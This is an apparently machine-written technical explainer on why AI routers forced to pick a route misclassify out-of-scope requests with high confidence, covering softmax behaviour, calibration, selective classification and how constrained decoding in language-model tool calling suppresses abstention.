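# Forced routing and abstention: why AI routers misclassify unfamiliar inputs with confidence, and how to let them decline

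## What a router decides, and what it means to abstain

A router is the component of a software system that reads an incoming request and chooses which tool, agent, language model or queue will handle it. It is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of several categories. Unlike most classifiers, a router triggers an action, such as starting a refund process, running a search or adding an item to someone's inbox. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, describes routing as classifying an input and directing it to a specialised follow-up task. In one of its examples, a customer service system sends general questions, refund requests and technical problems to separate processes.

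Suppose a shop runs an assistant of this kind with routes for billing, shipping and returns. A customer types "book me a dentist appointment". None of the routes fits, but the router has to pick one. In its training examples, "book" and "appointment" appear mostly in messages about arranging a delivery slot, so it picks shipping. The shipping agent looks up the customer's only open order, treats the message as a request to reschedule it, and books the next free slot, which delays a parcel due tomorrow until Friday. Nothing has crashed, and the logs show a valid label followed by a valid action.

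In forced routing, the router must choose one of the listed routes for every input. A router abstains when it chooses none of them. The fallback is whatever the system does next, such as asking the customer, calling a stronger model, handing over to a person or stopping. People who build dialogue systems have known for years that forced routing causes errors. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a personal-finance assistant that mistakes an unsupported question for a supported one and gives an unrelated reply. In 2018, Amazon added a fallback option to Alexa, its voice assistant. *Use the New Fallback Intent to Respond Gracefully to Unexpected Customer Requests* (Jeffress, 2018) explains that Alexa had previously tried to match everything a customer said to something the active app could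 do.

### Four kinds of router

An intent router maps what a user says to a purpose from a fixed list, such as checking a balance or requesting leave. Larson and colleagues built a dataset with 150 such intents. A tool router picks the function that a program should call. In *Selection Is Retrieval, Abstention Is Not*, Lee (2026) studied one for devices that must answer without a server. It chose from 70 local actions in response to requests in Korean and English. An agent router picks a specialised agent, usually a language model with its own instructions and tools. In *Towards Generalized Routing*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that one wrong selection can trigger more unsuitable calls later in the workflow.

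Model routers choose which language model will answer, often to avoid paying for a large one when a small one would do. The survey by Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, defines model routing as a single decision that maps a query to one model from a pool. It keeps this apart from cascading, where a small model tries first and a larger one takes over if the answer looks inadequate. (The gates inside mixture-of-experts networks also go by the name of routers, but they choose among parts of a single model and are a separate subject.)

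In practice the kinds overlap. AWS's *Workflow for routing* has one dispatcher that can delegate to a subagent, a tool or a workflow. Guo and colleagues' system tries its agents first, then chooses among language models if no agent can do the job.

Routers differ in what it means for no route to fit. For an intent or tool router, it mostly means that the catalogue has no matching entry, as when a shop has no dentist action. The meaning is less clear for a model router, because every language model will produce some answer to any query. A query is out of scope only if no model in the pool would answer it well enough, and somebody has to define "well enough". For an agent router, it can also depend on an earlier retrieval step. In *AgentGate* (2026), a design for networks of agents on edge devices, retrieval first draws up a shortlist, and the router then considers only the shortlisted agents.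 If retrieval leaves out the right agent, no agent on the list fits the request, even though the system could have handled it.

### From scores to a single route

The list of routes that a router can return is its label set. For each label, a typical classifier computes a raw score called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1. With K routes and logits z₁ to zₖ, route i receives

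pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ)]

If the dentist request produces logits of 2.0 for shipping, 0.5 for billing and 0.0 for returns, their exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 1.00, which total 10.04. Dividing each by that total gives 0.74 for shipping, 0.16 for billing and 0.10 for returns. The router takes the highest and discards the rest. The 0.74 can also serve as a confidence score, a number for ranking inputs by how likely the chosen route is to be right.

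The 0.74 is shipping's share of a fixed total that the formula divides among the listed routes, not a 74% chance that the customer wants shipping. Subtracting 6 from all three logits still gives 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10, because only the differences between logits count. Commercial products behave this way too. According to *Need for Out of Scope Intents*, a help page for Uniphore's intent engine, the confidence scores always add up to 100%, and by default the engine returns an intent only if it passes a 70% threshold, which the dentist request would. The page also tells developers to make sure that the engine can recognise out-of-scope input.

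Some routers don't use a softmax but still force a choice. A retrieval router compares the request with a written description of each route and ranks the routes by similarity, which avoids training a classifier. Srun, Adnan and colleagues (2026) note in *ADAPT* that such a router returns its top-scoring service even when no service covers the query. Lee counted how often this happens with BM25, a standard formula for ranking texts by shared terms. Of 150 requests that the device should have passed on to a server, BM25 picked a local action for 134.

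Lee argues that a router has to determine both which action in the catalogue is nearest to the request and whether any action there is valid, and that a ranking determines only the first. Some action always ranks nearest, even when none is valid.

### Three reasons for doubt

A router can have good reason to hesitate over a request that does belong to one of its routes. The shop's customers might send any of these:

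| Request | Right route | Similar to the training examples? | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Where is my order?" | Shipping | Yes | None |
| "Refund me for the parcel that never came" | Billing, shipping or returns | Yes | Ambiguous between routes |
| "My parcel has been on holiday longer than I have" | Shipping | No | Unfamiliar but in scope |
| "Is your shipping department hiring?" | None | In vocabulary, yes | Out of scope |
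| "Book me a dentist appointment" | None | No | Out of scope |

The joke about the parcel's holiday is out-of-distribution, meaning that it is unlike the data the shop used to train its router. It is still an ordinary shipping request, as any human clerk would see. The question about jobs uses familiar words but is out-of-scope, because none of the router's destinations handles it. Even a very good detector of unfamiliar inputs would therefore withhold the joke and let the jobs question through. Inputs are often both out-of-distribution and out-of-scope, as in the dentist example, which is probably why people use the terms interchangeably.

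*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, which declines inputs where a mistake is likely, from novelty rejection, which declines inputs very dissimilar from the training data. Neither tests whether an input is in scope, so both may miss the job-seeker, who may look neither ambiguous nor novel.

Unfamiliar wording alone can cause many routing errors. Lee wrote 164 requests in words close to the catalogue's and 166 that asked for catalogue actions in different words. BM25 found the right action for 162 of the matched requests and 85 of the paraphrases. Lee composed these requests for the test and made half of them deliberately awkward, so the overall error rate is a poor guide to real traffic. The contrast between the two halves is still striking, since both ask for things that the device can do.

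Evidence that a router can recognise out-of-scope requests therefore depends heavily on the choice of test inputs. Srun and colleagues define an in-scope query as one that belongs to exactly one specialist service, which excludes ambiguous queries by definition. In their main experiment, the specialists cover academic subjects such as astronomy and jurisprudence, while the off-topic queries are banking questions and requests to a general assistant. These differ from the in-scope queries in style as well as topic, so a router could reject many of them by style alone. Larson and colleagues set a harder test by collecting out-of-scope queries in the same style as the in-scope ones, such as "create a contact labeled mom". Crowd workers also found it hard to write such queries, and only about 69% of those they wrote in response to prompts aimed at out-of-scope topics were actually out of scope.

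Some designs detect uncertainty in one step and work out the reason for it in another. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) describes a classifier that handles easy inputs itself and forwards each uncertain one to a language model, along with its few most likely intents. The language model then either picks one of those intents or labels the input out of scope. In principle, this second step can correctly route an oddly worded request, provided that the right intent is on the shortlist.

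### Coverage and selective risk

Statisticians call a classifier's freedom to decline the reject option, an idea that goes back to work by Chow in the 1950s. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) describes such a classifier as a pair of functions. The function f makes the prediction, and g returns 1 to accept it or 0 to abstain, usually by checking whether a score reaches a threshold. Microsoft's *None intent* documents a simple commercial version, in which a built-in "None" label replaces the top intent whenever that intent's score is below a threshold the developer sets.

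Coverage and selective risk describe how such a router behaves. Suppose 100 requests arrive, the router sends 80 of them to a route, and 4 of those 80 go to a wrong one. Coverage is the share of inputs that get a route, here 80%, and the abstention rate is the remaining 20%. Selective risk is the error rate among the routed inputs, here 4 out of 80, or 5%. Dividing by all 100 would give 4%, which understates the error rate by counting abstentions as correct choices.

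It is easy to improve either number by making the other worse. A router that accepts one very easy request and declines the other 99 has a selective risk of zero. Neither number shows what was in the 20 withheld requests. Suppose that 8 of them were out of scope and the router would have routed the other 12 correctly. A forced router would then have made 12 errors in 100, the original 4 plus the 8. Abstention cut the error rate from 12% of all requests to 5% of accepted ones, but it also caused 12 cases of over-abstention, in which customers got a fallback when they could have had an answer.

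### Calibration and discrimination

Whether a threshold works depends on the score behind it, and a score can be good or bad in two quite separate ways.

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its observed accuracy. If the shop's router assigns a confidence of 0.8 to 50 requests and routes about 40 of them correctly, it is calibrated at that level. Fisch and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts cancer risk. If the model is calibrated, 70% of the patients it assigns a 0.7 risk should go on to develop cancer.

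Discrimination is how well the score ranks right choices above wrong ones, or in-scope inputs above out-of-scope ones. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the probability that a random right choice (or in-scope input) scores higher than a random wrong choice (or out-of-scope input). An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect ranking.

A router that is right 85% of the time and assigns 0.85 confidence to every request is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for abstention because no threshold can separate its mistakes from its successes. Fisch and colleagues make the same point about a model that always predicts the average. If a router instead gives 0.99 to every correct choice and 0.95 to every wrong one, its scores are badly inflated, but a threshold at 0.97 catches every error.

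For deciding when to abstain, a score's most important property is discrimination, or how well it separates requests the router can handle from those it can't. Recalibrating the score does little to improve this. Lee applied Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve that converts scores into better probabilities while keeping their order, to a gate built on BM25 scores. The average calibration error fell from 0.101 to 0.041, but the gate's AUROC for telling paraphrased requests from out-of-catalogue ones stayed at about 0.70. On requests that used the catalogue's own vocabulary, the uncalibrated gate had reached 0.959. The gate was good at detecting familiar words but much worse at telling an unfamiliar phrasing from a request outside the catalogue.

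### The claim in two parts

The case for letting routers decline is that forcing a choice hides uncertainty, and that abstention reveals it with acceptable drawbacks.

The bare label "shipping" omits the 0.74 score behind it, but the score itself may or may not reflect doubt. If the router computes a low score and then discards it, the system only needs a threshold. If the score is as high for the dentist as for a real parcel, it contains no sign of doubt, and the router needs some other source of information. The evidence so far is mixed. Srun and colleagues found that the best specialist's score is well above the median for in-scope queries and much less so for off-topic ones, which suggests that the information is there. For paraphrased requests, Lee's BM25 scores mostly lack it.

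Allowing a router to abstain also doesn't guarantee that it will abstain when it should. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that in tests where every available tool was irrelevant, leading language models still called one 19.8% of the time on average, even though they were free to call none. Error rates reached 37.5% among open-source models.

Larson and colleagues regard a needless fallback as the lesser error, because the user can try again or learn what the system supports. That seems right for a patient customer in a chat window, but much less obviously right when each abstention adds a case to someone's review queue, or when the request is urgent and the router would have sent it to the right place.

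## Why a classifier with no way to decline can be confident about unfamiliar inputs

The shop's router gave the dentist request a score of 0.74 for shipping, and the score could easily have been higher without the request fitting that category any better. This is partly because of the softmax formula and what it estimates, and partly because of the networks that produce the logits and how people train them.

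### Softmax keeps the gaps and drops the level

A three-way router might produce logits of 1, −2 and −2.5 for one request and 9, 6 and 5.5 for another. The softmax gives the leading route a probability of 0.926 in both cases. If logits measured evidence on a fixed scale, the first request would be a weak match for one route and a poor match for the rest, while the second would have a strong match.

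The second set is the first with 8 added throughout. Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(c), and that factor cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction. Only the gaps remain:

p₁ = 1 / [1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₂)) + exp(−(z₁ − z₃))]

Here the gaps are 3 and 3.5, so p₁ = 1 / (1 + 0.050 + 0.030) = 0.926. A request that matches every route badly, but one slightly less badly than the others, can therefore get the same score as a request that matches one route well.

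Ordinary training doesn't fix what the overall level of the logits means, because the training loss depends only on the softmax output, which stays the same if the network adds the same constant to every logit. A level of 9 is therefore not necessarily stronger evidence than a level of 1, although some detection methods do use raw logits.

The exponential also turns modest gaps between logits into near-certain probabilities. With two routes, the one with the higher logit gets a probability of 0.73 when the gap is 1, 0.95 when it is 3 and 0.993 when it is 5. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, cite this fast growth as a reason networks seldom spread their probability evenly over the classes for strange inputs. An even spread requires all the logits to be almost equal, and nothing in the shop's training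 data makes them so for dentists.

### The factor that the softmax leaves out

A router's owner wants the probability that shipping is the right destination for this message. That probability is a product:

P(shipping is right | request) = P(shipping | request, in scope) × P(in scope | request)

The softmax estimates the first factor, the probability that a route is right given that one of the listed routes is. If that factor is 0.926 and the request has a 5% chance of belonging to any listed route, the product is 0.0463. *Generalized ODIN* (2020), a method for detecting unfamiliar images, starts from the same identity written as a quotient. Dividing 0.0463 by 0.05 gives 0.926, so the softmax output can be high even when both probabilities in the quotient are small.

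The second factor in *Generalized ODIN* is the probability that an input comes from the training distribution. This is slightly different from what a router needs, because the joke about the parcel on holiday would get a low probability even though it belongs to shipping.

Ordinary training can't supply either version. Every example in the shop's training set belongs to some route, so the second factor always equals 1 and the classifier has no contrasting examples to learn it from. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) base their whole argument in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* on this mismatch. They argue that a classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently mislabel an airplane, which looks like neither, if it happens to have a feature that separates cats from dogs.

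They demonstrated the problem with a small network trained on images of airplanes, cats and trucks. When they showed it images of dogs, its internal features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, because the three-way task did not require features that separate the two. A detector that measured distance from the training examples in that feature space reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Similarly, a router that recognises shipping requests by words like "book" and "appointment" has trouble separating them from the dentist request.

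Large pre-trained models do better, as one would expect from models that learn many features the immediate task doesn't need, but the improvement is slow. Li and colleagues took a very large image model, pre-trained on internet-scale data, and fitted a linear classifier to labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that no real detector has. On a difficult test set, the classifier still fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC.

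Calibration doesn't solve this problem either. A router can be perfectly calibrated on in-scope requests, so that it correctly routes 92.6% of those it scores at 0.926, and still give the out-of-scope dentist request a score of 0.926.

### Far from the training data

The formula and the missing factor allow high confidence on a strange input, but they don't require it. In ReLU networks, a large family built from units that pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, it must occur for some inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showing that scaling up almost any input far enough makes such a network arbitrarily confident.

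The theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers followed by a linear output. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions. Inside region l, the logits are a linear function plus a constant, f(x) = Vˡx + aˡ, where Vˡ has one row for each class. The theorem assumes that no Vˡ contains two identical rows and that inputs may grow without limit. Then for almost every input x, there is a class k whose softmax probability at the scaled input αx tends to 1 as α grows.

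The proof is short. Multiplying x by larger and larger numbers traces a straight ray out from the origin. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one can't return to it, and since there are finitely many, the ray eventually stays in one for good. From then on, the gap between the leading class k and any other class j is

α(vₖ − vⱼ)·x + (aₖ − aⱼ)

where vₖ and vⱼ are the two classes' rows of V. The constants stay put while the first term grows in proportion to α, so every gap widens without limit and the softmax goes to 1. A tie for the lead would break the argument. Distinct rows rule out ties for all but a negligible set of inputs, hence "almost every".

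An old-fashioned text router shows the effect. Suppose the shop's router counts words and multiplies the counts by learned weights, with no constants added, which makes it a linear function with a single region. The dentist request produced logits of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.0. If a customer pastes the message three times, every count triples, so the logits become 6.0, 1.5 and 0.0, and shipping's share rises from 0.74 to 0.99.

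A threshold on the softmax can't catch such inputs, because they score at least as high as genuine ones. Dividing all the logits by a constant, the usual way to soften overconfident scores, only moves the problem farther from the training data, because the gaps between logits keep growing with distance. Radial basis function networks avoid the problem because their outputs depend on distance from the training points. Hein and colleagues proved that these networks approach equal probabilities for all classes far from the data.

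They also tested the theorem on image classifiers of the time. They multiplied random noise by an increasing factor until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and between 8 and 28 for three networks trained on colour images. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so most of these inputs were no longer valid images. When they forced the values back into the valid range, each network still assigned more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

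Training a classifier to be less confident on noise does not necessarily make it less confident on other unfamiliar inputs. One method that penalises confidence on noise was tested with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On noise, it cut the average top probability from 0.83 to 0.10, which means the probability was spread evenly across the ten classes. On photographs from the related CIFAR-100 set, the average was still 0.76. This is discouraging for a shop's router, because people rarely send it noise but often send requests that resemble the ones it handles.

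The theorem doesn't apply directly to a current text router. Most modern language encoders read a sequence of tokens, each with a fixed vector, so nobody can multiply a message by 28. They also contain layer normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such step anywhere in a network keeps its expected output bounded, however far the input lies from the training data. The proof covers infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on squared error, so it is only a guide to how a real router behaves.

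A classifier can be very confident even if its logits are bounded. With two routes, a logit gap that levels off at 9 gives the higher-scoring route a probability of about 0.9999. In Ziomek and colleagues' small experiments, outputs quickly flattened outside the training range. A classifier that did the same might keep whatever confidence it had near the edge of its training data.

### What training on hard labels rewards

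Training examples usually carry hard labels, which assign a message entirely to one route, such as shipping. The standard loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. With two routes, a gap of 3 in favour of the correct one gives a loss of 0.049, and a gap of 6 gives 0.0025. The loss never reaches zero, so training can keep reducing it by widening gaps on examples that the network already gets right. One easy way to do this is to enlarge the weights of the last layer, which also widens the gaps for every request outside the training set.

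*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gave the standard account of overconfidence. It compared an older five-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the deeper network was more accurate but much too confident. In one training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse. Greater depth, greater width and a weaker penalty on large weights were all associated with poorer calibration, although the researchers did not claim that these factors caused it.

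Model size and memorisation can't fully explain overconfidence. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes work by Bai and colleagues showing that logistic regression is inherently overconfident, even with few parameters and plenty of data.

Some current networks are still overconfident, but others are not. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three recent image architectures with three older ones and found that the recent ones were underconfident on familiar images. ConvNeXt, one of the recent designs, was right 86.2% of the time, with an average gap of 0.094 between confidence and accuracy, mostly due to underconfidence. An older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time, with a smaller gap of 0.038.

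When the researchers blurred or otherwise corrupted the images, confidence rose relative to accuracy in every architecture. The older networks went from overconfident to extremely overconfident. The newer ones had been underconfident, and the same shift partly offset this, so their calibration improved. On four sets of medical images, however, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers regardless of generation. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) also cites earlier work that found medical image classifiers consistently overconfident even after recalibration.

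"Modern neural networks are overconfident" is therefore out of date as a general statement. This matters less for forced routing, because Hekler and colleagues tested only images, and every corrupted image still had a correct label on the list. A blurred photograph of a cat, for example, still shows a cat. A router could avoid overconfidence as well as the newer networks do on such inputs and still have no estimate of whether any of its routes applies.

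### Something is always nearest

Retrieval routers have the same defect, even though they don't use a softmax. The keyword router in Lee's study, for example, sent most out-of-catalogue requests to a local action. If the shop used a retrieval router, the dentist request might score 0.31 for similarity to shipping, 0.22 for billing and 0.18 for returns. All three are poor matches, but the router picks the highest score, so it sends the request to shipping.

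Similarity scores have one advantage over softmax probabilities, which is that they don't have to add up to a fixed total. All three scores can be low at once, and a developer could in principle take that as a sign that no action fits. This sign was weak in Lee's tests, where the top keyword score separated paraphrased in-catalogue requests from out-of-catalogue ones with an AUROC of 0.610. The margin between the best and second-best actions had an AUROC of 0.569.

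Developers can also lose the advantage by converting similarities into probabilities. If the shop divides its three scores by 0.05 to widen the gaps between them and then applies a softmax, the dentist's score of 0.31 becomes a probability of 0.81.

### When confidence does fall

Even so, softmax confidence is often quite good at spotting unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained ordinary classifiers on images, text and speech, took the top softmax probability as their only signal, and measured how well it ranked familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones. The table below shows some of their results. Its third column adds a distinction they did not draw, between inputs with no correct label on the list and inputs that are merely different.

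| Classifier trained on | Unfamiliar inputs | Does a listed label fit? | Mean top probability on them | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Random Gaussian noise | No | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Handwritten digits | Typeface characters | No | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 15 newsgroup topics | 5 other newsgroup topics | No | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 6 news subjects | 2 other news subjects | No | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 40 news subjects | 12 other news subjects | No | 0.47 | 0.95 |
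| Sentiment of film reviews | Product reviews | Yes | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Parts of speech in newspaper text | Weblogs | Yes | 0.93 | 0.61 |

In the first row, the digit classifier was on average 91% confident about pure noise, but its confidence still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90 because real digits usually scored even higher. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that the probability is misleading when taken at face value but remains useful for comparing inputs.

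The rows on newsgroups and news subjects are closest to a router's problem, because the text's topic is missing from the list. Their AUROC ranges from 0.75 to 0.95, a wide spread for such similar tasks. In the last two rows, the text is unfamiliar but the model may still label it correctly. Product reviews are either positive or negative, so a sentiment classifier might well get them right, but a confidence threshold would withhold many of them. A part-of-speech tagger's confidence barely fell on weblogs, which may be fine, since the words in a blog have parts of speech too.

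*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) offers two reasons why confidence falls at all on unfamiliar inputs, given that nobody trained it to. First, a deep network keeps the features that separate its training classes and discards most of the rest. An unfamiliar image seldom contains those features, or contains them in odd combinations, so the activations in the final layer tend to be weak or jumbled. Second, trained networks tend to space their classes evenly in that layer, which leaves plenty of room near the boundaries between classes, where confidence is low.

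Weak activations reverse the effect of the scaling in Hein's theorem, so they lower confidence. If the final layer's activations are half as strong and the constants are negligible, the logit gaps also halve. Gaps of 3 and 3.5 become 1.5 and 1.75, and the top probability drops from 0.926 to 0.72. Pearce and colleagues argue that the familiar diagrams showing confidence rising away from the data are misleading, because the obvious way to make an input strange in two dimensions is to magnify it, whereas images, text and audio have limited ranges. They tested the filter idea by feeding about 100 million random black-and-white patterns to a digit classifier. The patterns it classified most confidently had recognisable traces of digits.

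They then estimated how much each cause contributes to the score's remaining errors. Using entropy, which measures how widely the softmax spreads its probability, networks trained from scratch on five image collections had an average AUROC of 88.4%. Inputs that landed in regions of unduly high confidence, together with ambiguous training examples, accounted for 4.2 points of the shortfall from 100%. The other 7.4 points came from overlap, where an unfamiliar input produced much the same final-layer activations as a training example, so no score computed from that layer can separate the two. The error on the question about jobs in the shipping department probably comes from overlap.

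Networks pre-trained on a large image collection and then fine-tuned did far better, averaging 99.5%, but their task was to distinguish very different images, such as pets and satellite photographs. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they drew their unfamiliar images from unrelated datasets and that the score may work less well on other kinds. A shop's out-of-scope messages are closer to the ones it can handle, because they come from the same customers and are written in the same style.

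### A good ranking can still let most errors through

Li and colleagues judge similar scores much more harshly, partly because they report a different metric. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, then counted how many unfamiliar images also passed. Across 14 image models and several logit-based scores, an average of over 60% of unfamiliar images passed.

This can happen even when the AUROC is respectable. One of Hein and colleagues' ordinary networks, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs of house numbers, had an AUROC of 0.850, but the threshold that let through 95% of familiar images also let through 78% of the house numbers. The AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, while a shop that will turn away at most 5% of its genuine customers can use only the few most lenient ones.

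Genuine requests that receive low confidence make this worse. Li and colleagues studied photographs containing objects from more than one class, for which low confidence is reasonable. The scores separated these from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The shop would have the same problem with "Refund me for the parcel that never came", which concerns both a refund and a delivery. To accept that request, it must set the threshold low enough that it also accepts many requests that fit none of its categories.

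Some of their evidence is less relevant to routing. They took a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and found that over 95% of the examples in SNLI, a different collection, passed as familiar. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so a router should accept those inputs. Their other text test is better evidence of a problem. It used a collection of questions paired with sentences that may answer them, and over 92% of those examples passed as familiar.

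Faulty benchmarks can also exaggerate the failure. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examines a test suite whose "unfamiliar" set included a class the classifier had been trained on. Correcting that error raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

### What taking the highest score throws away

Forced routing doesn't always produce confident errors. The top probability often drops when an out-of-scope request lacks the features that separate the routes, but it may stay as high as for an in-scope request if those features are present.

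The decision rule treats both cases alike. *ACE-Router* (2026), a router for tools and agents, selects the most probable candidate from a list fixed in advance, whether that candidate's probability is 0.99 or 0.34. If the shop's genuine parcel questions nearly always score above 0.95, the dentist question's 0.74 is a usable warning, even though it looks high on its own. A router that returns only the label "shipping" discards that warning.

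Hendrycks and Gimpel's news classifier had 40 subjects to choose from. On stories from 12 other subjects, its top probability averaged 0.47, so a threshold could have held many of them back. Without one, the classifier would have assigned each story to one of its 40 subjects.

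## Language models that must choose from a fixed list

A router built on a language model can, by default, answer with any text. It could answer the dentist request by saying that the shop doesn't book dentists. Developers usually restrict it to a fixed list of routes, because the next program needs a route name rather than a sentence.

### Ways of forcing a choice

The mildest method is a prompt such as "Reply with exactly one of billing, shipping or returns." The model will usually comply, but it may instead write "This isn't a shipping question." If the code that reads the reply looks for the first route name in the text, it finds "shipping" and sends the dentist request to the shipping agent.

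An output schema, which formally describes the permitted reply, is stricter. It can contain an enum, a list of the only values that a field may take. OpenAI's current developer guide, *Function calling*, recommends enums to "make invalid states unrepresentable". It also recommends always using strict mode, which makes calls follow the schema reliably. In strict mode, developers must mark every field as required, so a route field with three permitted values will contain one of the three. If the shop's developer didn't think of dentists, the schema can't represent "no route applies". The developer can avoid this by adding null to the field's permitted types, which lets the model leave the route empty.

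Developers can also require a tool call through a setting named tool_choice. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes almost the same options as OpenAI's guide, under slightly different names:

| Behaviour | OpenAI | Anthropic | Can the model decline every tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides whether to call a tool | auto (default) | auto (default when there are tools) | Yes |
| The model must call some tool | required | any | No |
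| The model must call one named tool | forced function | tool | No |
| The model can't call tools | none | none | It has no choice |

In *New API feature*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, someone asked whether the "required" setting would return an empty list when no tool fitted. A reply said that the model has to pick the most relevant tool "even if none really fits the prompt", and that "auto" allows it to return nothing. *How to force tool calling behavior*, a help page for the LangChain programming library, gives an example in which the developer forces a model to use one of its tools and asks it "What day is today?" The model calls the addition tool with the numbers 2 and 3.

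This setting has legitimate uses. OpenAI's *Using Tool Required for Customer Service* builds a customer-service assistant around it to guarantee that the program always gets a tool call to execute. Any way of declining must then also be a tool. Some configurations don't allow forcing. Anthropic warns that "any" and "tool" cause an error when a developer manually turns on extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers.

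### What the mask removes

Constrained decoding is the standard way to enforce a list of allowed answers. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the network computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A constrained decoder intervenes between these two operations. It works out which tokens could still lead to an allowed answer, given what the model has written so far, and sets the logits of all the others to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the forbidden tokens get no probability and the softmax divides everything among the rest. If pᵢ is the original probability of an allowed token, its new probability is

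qᵢ = pᵢ / (sum of p over all allowed tokens)

Suppose a model without constraints would assign a probability of 0.90 to "none", 0.06 to tool A and 0.04 to tool B. If the developer's list contains only the two tools, the decoder masks "none" and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Tool A rises from 0.06 to 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.60, and tool B rises from 0.04 to 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.40, so the model calls tool A.

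A model that had assigned probabilities of 0.60 to tool A and 0.40 to tool B from the start would produce the same output. Unlike a classifier trained only on in-scope requests, this model estimated whether any route applied, but the decoder discarded the estimate.

The more probability the mask removes, the more it distorts the distribution. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement* (a different paper from the study of device actions), credits Reddy and colleagues with the formal version of this point. In their terms, masking finds the permitted distribution closest to the original, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. That divergence is −ln(Z), where Z is the probability that survives the mask. In the example, Z is 0.10, so the divergence is 2.3. If the mask had removed only a tenth of the probability, the divergence would be about 0.11.

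Route names often take several tokens, which adds another distortion because the decoder checks each token without looking ahead. Suppose the first token is "shipping" with probability 0.50, but 0.45 of that belongs to refusals like "Shipping can't book dentists", leaving 0.05 for the plain answer "shipping". The plain answer "billing" has probability 0.20, so it is four times as probable as "shipping" among complete permitted answers. But the decoder compares only first tokens, so it gives "shipping" a probability of 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.71. Once the model has written "shipping", the decoder blocks the rest of the refusal, and the router sends the message to shipping.

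A mask can also suppress tool calls. Lee describes an experiment by Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) in which a reply schema stopped every open-weight model they tested from calling any tool. The schema never allowed the angle bracket that those models use to begin a tool call.

### A constraint that still allows "None"

The obvious remedy is to put "none" on the list. Lee tested what a constraint does to abstention when the list includes it.

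*The Format Tax*, a 2026 paper that Lee cites, found that asking a model for JSON, a common structured format, lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and that enforcing the format lowered it by only 1.6 more. But the paper excluded tool calls, where a constraint determines which answers the model can give, not just how it writes them.

Lee took 200 requests from MetaTool, a benchmark for tool choice, and used each one twice. In one version, the ten tools on offer include the right one. In the other they don't, and the correct answer is "None". Three Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, answered all 400 items in English and again with the user's request translated into Korean. The prompt told them to answer "None" if no tool applied. For a given item it was identical in three conditions:

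- In the free condition, the model could write up to 256 tokens.
- In the stopped condition, it could write anything, but only until the first line break.
- In the constrained condition, it had the same single line and could write only one of the ten tool names or "None".

The stopped condition, between the free and constrained ones, let Lee measure the effect of stopping early separately from that of the mask. Comparing only the free and constrained conditions would mix the two effects. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

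| Model and language | Abstention: stopping | Abstention: masking | Abstention: both | Tool selection: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | −6.0 | −23.5 | −29.5 | +17.0 |
| 0.6B, Korean | −20.0 | +19.5 | −0.5 | +20.0 |
| 1.7B, English | −2.5 | −24.0 | −26.5 | +11.2 |
| 1.7B, Korean | −11.5 | −13.0 | −24.5 | +10.1 |
| 4B, English | 0.0 | −8.8 | −8.8 | +59.6 |
| 4B, Korean | −0.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 | +62.7 |

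The full constraint clearly reduced abstention accuracy in four of the six cases compared with free generation, and clearly improved it in none. In the worst case, the smallest model, tested in English, correctly declined 35.5% of the requests that no tool fitted, down from 65%. Tool selection improved in all six cases.

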